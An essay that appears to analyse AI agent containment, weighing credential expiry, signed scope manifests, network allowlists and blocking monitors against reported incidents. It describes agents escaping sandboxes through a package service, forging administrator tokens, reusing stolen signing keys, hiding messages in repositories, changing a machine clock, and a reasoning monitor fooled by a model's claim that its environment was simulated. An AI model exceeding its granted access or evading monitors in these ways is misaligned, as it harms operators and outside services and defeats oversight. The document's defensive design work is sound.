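The agents at Hugging Face went from running commands on one server to administrator-level control across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. A permission lasting a day would not have expired in that time. A check that can block an action before it happens helps where an expiry time doesn't. In tests, Anthropic's new blocking monitors reliably caught the kind of behaviour seen in its incidents. Monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's conclusion that the environment was simulated. A check on the action itself, such as an upload to a public registry, doesn't depend on the model's explanation of it.

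Expiry also doesn't undo what the holder has already done. On 19 July, agents running a different model found signing-key material that earlier agents had left in the package service. They used it to make a new administrator token and regained control long after the earlier runs had ended. The next day, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages.

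A company can reduce this problem by recording everything a run creates and deleting it when the run's permission ends. It also has to replace every key the run could have read. A service can give new accounts the same end time as the permission that created them, much as a sub-agent's permission ends with its parent's. This fails if the agent exploits a flaw to create the account, because the service may never apply the rule. Clean-up also cannot recover copied data. Agents downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories, and only a limit on what they could read or send out would have prevented that.

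### Access without an issuer

Nobody issued a permission for the internet connection in Anthropic's tests, so there was nothing to expire. The models then used weak passwords and pages that required no login. The remedy is a network that blocks every destination not on an approved list. The block has to be tested, and it has to be enforced by machines the agent can't change. Anthropic thinks carefully checking every path to the internet before the tests began could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely.

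OpenAI's agents had no direct internet connection, but the package service did, and the agents exploited it to reach the internet. OpenAI now puts one layer of network controls around each sandbox and another around the group of servers that hosts it. It describes security changes to networks, sandboxes, testing and monitoring, but none specific to how long credentials last. Those priorities seem reasonable after this incident, though shortening the lifetimes of the package service's tokens would have taken little effort.

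An agent may also control the issuer. In June the package service accepted a forged token and returned a genuine one with administrator rights. After the signing key was stolen in July, agents could give tokens any expiry time, as the Storm-0558 hackers could at Microsoft in 2023.

In one training episode described by OpenAI, a model had to make a post on a test website show a particular time, but the website offered no way to set it. The model found that its browser had full control of the machine and used that control to change the recorded time. OpenAI describes no case in which an agent changed a clock to extend a permission, but if the same machine had been checking the end time of a lease, the model could have altered that too. The issuer, its signing key and the verifier's clock therefore belong on machines that the agent cannot reach, even through a service it is allowed to use.

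All these measures depend on people acting on what they find. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity. Staff traced it to the test and advised that there was no need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such signs. Requiring someone to renew the test every day might not have helped, since the people who looked at the evidence allowed the test to continue.

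OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they receive a severe alert and can't show within 30 minutes that it is false. It is also working on software that would stop a test if nobody responds to the alert. The test would then need a person's decision to continue, as with a lease, but only after an alert.

### Signed scopes with an end date

Raftari proposes a five-stage cycle for approving and checking agent tests, together with five layers of controls. The first layer includes a scope manifest, a signed file that software can read and enforce. The manifest lists the targets an agent may attack, the destinations it must avoid, the data and actions it may use, and an expiry date. Each run also gets its own narrow credentials that expire quickly. Before each action *a*, a policy check outside the agent computes

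Allow(*a*) = [*a* is a permitted action] × [its target is on the list] × [its risk is below the threshold] × [the lease is valid]

Each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false, so one false statement blocks the action. In the Mythos 5 incident, the lease would have been valid while the test ran, so the expiry date would not have stopped the upload. The list of targets would have stopped it, because PyPI would not have been on the list. The same is probably true of the other Anthropic incidents.

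Some evidence suggests that a stated scope helps even without enforcement. When Anthropic reran parts of the Opus 4.7 incident with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often. But in a simulated exercise based on the incidents, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, and two newer models roughly 30%. Anthropic is unsure how well these simulations predict behaviour on real systems, but the results still favour Raftari's view that software has to enforce the scope.

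The manifest cannot correct errors in the list that people write. Rashidi notes that every enforcement mechanism in the papers surveyed assumes an honest policy author and does not address mistakes in the policy. In the Opus 4.7 incident, the fictional target shared its name with a real website, so a manifest that listed the target by name could have authorised the attack on the real company. To prevent this, Raftari recommends checking the names of test targets against real systems before each run.

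OpenAI's package service is a harder case because the agents needed it, so it would have been on the list and fetching a package would have been permitted. The policy check would have had to detect when a package request was really a message or a route to the internet. Raftari proposes treating such services as part of the security boundary and enforcing network limits separately.

The proposal also lets an agent report that it can't proceed, ask for a review, or end its task. These options may matter more than the expiry date when the task is impossible, as it was for the agents in OpenAI's test and for an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that could not abort. An agent that can give up its permission early has less reason to look for another way to finish.

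After an incident, Raftari would allow tests to resume only once there is evidence that the cause is gone and a supervised attack on the new controls has failed. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, two days after it shut down the compromised package service. It had fixed the flaw it knew about, but its incident response leaders did not yet know about the message board or understand its importance. Agents were on the internet again on 8 July. A stricter condition for restarting might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, if the supervised test of the new controls had found the second route out.

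Raftari presents the design as a research programme and has not tested it. The paper relies largely on accounts by the companies involved, and on press reports for Gemini. One of its seven hypotheses compares enforced scopes with written instructions, and another compares separate credentials and storage for each run with shared ones, but none isolates the effect of expiry. A simple experiment could isolate it by giving agents the same tasks and scope, varying whether their credentials last ten minutes, a day or the whole run, and leaving some old credentials where the agents can find them.
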